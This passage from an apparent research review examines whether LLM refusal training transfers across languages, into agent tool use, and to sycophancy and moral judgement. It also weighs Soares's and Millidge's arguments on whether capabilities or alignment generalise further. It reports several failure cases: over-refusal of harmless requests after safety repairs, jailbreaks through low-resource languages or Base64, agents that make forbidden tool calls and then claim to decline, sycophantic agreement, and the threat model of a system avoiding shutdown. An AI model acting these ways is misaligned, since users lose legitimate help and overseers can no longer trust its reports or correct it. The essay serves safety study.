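A repair that makes a model refuse more often may also make it refuse harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a repaired model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones will refuse about 55 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Yang and colleagues do not report how often LASA refuses harmless requests. This is a serious omission, because LASA inserts an instruction to refuse whenever its classifier flags a request. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless English requests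 that sound dangerous. Wrong refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama and from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest doesn't measure wrong refusals in Swahili, where Olmo's rose sharply after multilingual safety training. Aziz and colleagues did test harmless requests in low-resource languages when they recalibrated refusal thresholds.

General ability mostly survives the narrower repairs. After LASA, Qwen's score on mathematics problems in other languages fell from 61.1% to 59.4%, and Llama's rose slightly. Training every parameter is riskier: when Zhang and colleagues did this to Gemma, its MMLU score fell from 79.04% to 12.88%, well below chance. That version's low harmful compliance (1.02% on AdvBench) is weak evidence of safety if the model can no longer answer multiple-choice questions.

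When only real refusals count as safe, no repair has yet helped much in a language the model hardly understands. *MPO* lowered Qwen's Swahili failure rate on MultiJail only from 98.1% to 92.4%, even with Swahili examples in the training data. The experiments on LASA, *MPO* and the pathway method also left out Yoruba, Zulu and Amharic, where models seem to have the weakest signal of harm. The hardest languages in most of these experiments were Swahili and Bengali, which have far more text than those three.

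Most of the experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. LASA's average harmful compliance stayed at about 4% across that range. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with balanced data, but they tested only European languages. Larger commercial models may already share enough between languages for ordinary safety training to transfer. If so, these repairs would matter mainly for smaller models.

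The tests also consist almost entirely of translated English requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that requests adapted to local people and institutions exposed failures that translations missed. Oppong and colleagues, who also recommend testing beyond translated benchmarks, found little difference between the two, but the models they tested almost never refused either kind. A difference should be easier to see in a repaired model that refuses most translated requests. A request written originally in Swahili about a local scam or ethnic slur would test whether the model had learned to recognise harm in Swahili or only the kinds of harm found in English test sets.

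## What the language evidence says about safety training in general

Changing a request's language can take it outside the conditions in which a model learned to refuse. So can changing its format, as encoding requests in Base64 did with GPT-4 in 2023, or changing the setting. Developers now often run models as agents, which use tools to do things like send a payment or open a patient's records. Most safety training deals with sentences, but an agent can do harm through its tools without writing a harmful sentence.

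### From chat to agent tasks

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, first as ordinary chat and then in a matching version with tools. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by asking for protected data or skipping a required approval.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe calls, all requests (%) | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat (%) |
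|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

The last column is the paper's main measure and, like Migone's conditional failure rate, can't fall below zero. Subtracting one rate from the other shows that only Qwen got much worse. Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. That comparison is rough, though, because a chat reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Command R also looks safe mainly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests; all of those calls were unsafe.

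The table does show that a refusal in chat can reveal little about how a model behaves with tools. Qwen made unsafe tool calls for 51.9% of the requests it had refused in chat, only slightly below the 54.4% for all requests.

The results inside the models resemble those for language. Average harm scores were lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a low score predicted an unsafe call in all five (AUC 0.76–0.86). In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the refusal directions computed with and without tools were fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.74–0.80). But restoring the score to its chat value prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool. The refusal direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

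Leading commercial models have a related problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their final message. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, or in about 5% of the harmful runs. In some of these cases, the model may have declined only after the tool had returned sensitive data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training on text shapes what a model writes without directly governing which tools it uses.

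Agent tasks help to separate poor comprehension from narrow safety training, which are hard to tell apart in the language studies. A model that fails to refuse harmful requests in Zulu may have seen too little Zulu, but the models in the agent experiments had no such trouble understanding the requests, which they refused in chat. Safety training can therefore be too narrow even where comprehension is good. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of the tools. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording, since the tool versions named particular tools, and a model with tools has usually been rewarded in training for using them.

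### Sycophancy, honesty and moral judgement

If safety training usually generalises narrowly, other trained traits should also weaken when the language changes. The best-studied of these traits is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages. They wrote two replies to each opinion, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and recorded which had the higher probability per token under each model. The agreeing reply scored higher more often in five languages almost absent from instruction-tuning data, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points in Llama 3.1 to 36.4 in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M showed no such increase in the low-resource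 group, which includes Hindi and Tamil. In Qwen, the difference was about as large for neutral subjects (18.2 points) as for dangerous ones (19.8), so the failure was not specific to safety.

Poor comprehension could explain some of this. A model that understood neither reply would pick each about half the time, so a rate that rises towards 50% may only reflect guessing. Some rates passed 70%, which guessing can't explain. Poor comprehension still might, because an agreeing reply may repeat more of the user's own words, and repetition is easy to predict even in a language the model hardly knows.

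Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, controlled for ignorance by counting how often a model changed an initially correct answer when the user objected. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 64.3% of its correct answers in English, its most accurate language, but only 10.4% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini varied much less across the six languages, with rates between 16.4% and 25.6%. The test used only 100 questions per language from each of two question sets, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Qwen's English and Japanese rates is large.

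The two studies seem to conflict, but poor transfer between languages could explain both results. Preference training can teach a model to agree with users, because people tend to reward agreement, and developers then train against the habit. A model should be most sycophantic in English if the habit transfers poorly, and least sycophantic in English if the correction does. Sycophancy is therefore a weak test of how well safety training transfers. Giving each reply a single label can also hide sycophancy. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often buried their disagreement in affirmative or indirect phrasing, in languages from English to Yoruba.

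Honesty is even harder to separate from ability. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found more unsupported statements in lower-resource languages, particularly Icelandic, but a model can make these by misreading a text, without being dishonest. Declining to solve a problem that has no solution is more like refusal. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), models that were warned about such mathematics problems flagged them about equally often in English, French and Greek, provided their original training was multilingual. But they wrongly flagged more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. They were still willing to decline in those languages, but were worse at judging when to do so. Aziz and colleagues' models likewise refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages, but also refused far fewer harmful ones.

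Models' moral judgements also vary by language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 open models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with those of native speakers. Agreement, measured by F1, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Reasoning varied less in the one model whose explanations they analysed in detail. Arguments from consequences were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were. The low agreement in Hindi could reflect the models' weaker Hindi, different moral standards or both. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) notes that most such tests change the language of the question and of the reasoning together, so the results can't show which change altered the verdict.

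In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), Weeber, Ceron and Padó used DPO on English statements from party manifestos to push two small models to the left or right. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English. Preference training in one language can therefore change a model's behaviour in others. The result doesn't show that opinions transfer further than refusals, because all five languages have plenty of text, and refusals learned in English also transfer well to most such languages.

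### Whether capabilities or alignment generalise further

The best-known argument about this asymmetry comes from Nate Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that an AI system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intended.

1. At some point, a system will become good at subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering, much as humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved for other purposes.
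2. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training of almost any kind pulls a system towards general ability.
3. Those lessons leave open what the system uses its ability for, and nothing pulls as strongly towards the aims its developers want.
4. Training can therefore produce aims that match the intended ones only in familiar situations. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex because it spread their genes, and humans later invented contraception.
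5. Greater ability also puts pressure on trained restraints, because a system can pursue almost any aim better if nobody shuts it down.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) gives an example of the third step. If training has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2, its code will fail, and a capable model can find and correct the mistake. If training has instead taught it to value making people dependent on it, no failed calculation will reveal that as an error, and the model will judge the desire by the values it already has.

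Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly on the grounds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. He points out that a reward model is often a small addition to a language model, which suggests that judging takes little extra training, and that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, but there is no equally simple rule for acting well under uncertainty. People rarely mistake terrible outcomes for good ones but often fail to achieve what they want, and children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns about those values as part of learning about the world. Millidge accepts that a system may exploit errors in a reward model, and that it is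 unclear how to make an agent act on the values it has learned.

That last concession is close to the real disagreement. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he doesn't deny that models can learn what people value. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a reply to both sides, traces the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay closely involved, they can say what they want each time a system discovers a new option, but if the system keeps learning and inventing by itself, its motives have to survive changes that nobody anticipated. Byrnes leans towards pessimism and argues that the models available in early 2025 couldn't settle the matter, because they didn't yet learn in this open-ended way.

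### What refusals can show about values

These arguments concern what a system is trying to achieve, while the language studies mostly count refusals. A model that refuses in English and complies in Swahili needn't have different goals in the two languages. It may register the harm too weakly in Swahili to trigger a refusal, or have learned refusals that depend on English openings. Even models' answers about values are uncertain evidence of their values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) cites research in which models' stated values changed with the wording of the question and often differed from their behaviour.

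The language evidence still supports the inference that a trained behaviour can apply in fewer situations than the understanding it is supposed to govern, so developers can't assume that a safeguard works wherever the model is capable. But this is weak support for Soares. He expects alignment to fail when a system becomes much stronger, whereas refusals fail most often in languages where the model is relatively weak. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili also shows no sign of working against its restraints.

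The evidence for Millidge's view is also mixed. Reward models trained in one language can judge text in another, and Qwen's activations carry a usable signal of harm in Swahili even though the model seldom refuses in that language. In those cases, judgement generalised further than the behaviour that should follow from it. In the lowest-resource languages, judgement failed too, both in Llama 2's reward model and in the classifiers for Yoruba and Zulu. Millidge's advice about uncertainty would also require models to be cautious in unfamiliar languages, which they aren't automatically. Developers would have to train that caution, and models would then refuse more harmless requests.

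Evidence that a model had different values in each language would need to show its aims diverging consistently across many kinds of task, including tasks where refusal plays no part and the model understands both languages well. The political results and the spread of emergent misalignment suggest instead that broad tendencies are at least partly shared across languages. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) found a pattern similar to the one in refusals. Models answered the same dilemma differently in different languages, but directions that steered a model's values in one language also worked in others.

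### Whether better models will close the gap

The problem may be temporary. If larger models share more between languages, a refusal learned in English should reach further. Some results fit this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in all four languages of *AIR-BENCH Live*. In Meta's original Llama 3.1 models, the difference in harmful compliance between Krasnodębska and colleagues' two groups of European languages was about 16 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 3 at 70 billion.

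Size alone doesn't guarantee this. When the same researchers retrained both models to refuse using only English, the larger one had the wider gap afterwards, partly because the smaller one so often refused in English. Among the models that Shah and colleagues tested, the largest, Sarvam-M, had the widest gap in sycophancy. They conclude that training data coverage matters and size doesn't. That goes too far, because the six models come from different developers and differ in much besides size. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of tool use has the same weakness. After refusing in chat, the 70-billion-parameter Llama made unsafe calls less than half as often as the much smaller Qwen, but more than twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter Command R.

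Comparisons between model generations are also hard to interpret, because newer models have usually had more safety training as well as more text. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found much less sycophancy in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku than in earlier models, though the amount still depended on the language. Thoresen and Smart similarly found fewer hallucinations in larger models, but still more in Icelandic than in English.

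A more capable model can also be less safe in some languages at first. It may learn enough Hmong to give useful answers to harmful requests before it reliably refuses them, as happened with GPT-4 and requests encoded in Base64. If so, better models could close the gap between capability and safety in Swahili while opening one in a language that earlier models couldn't use.
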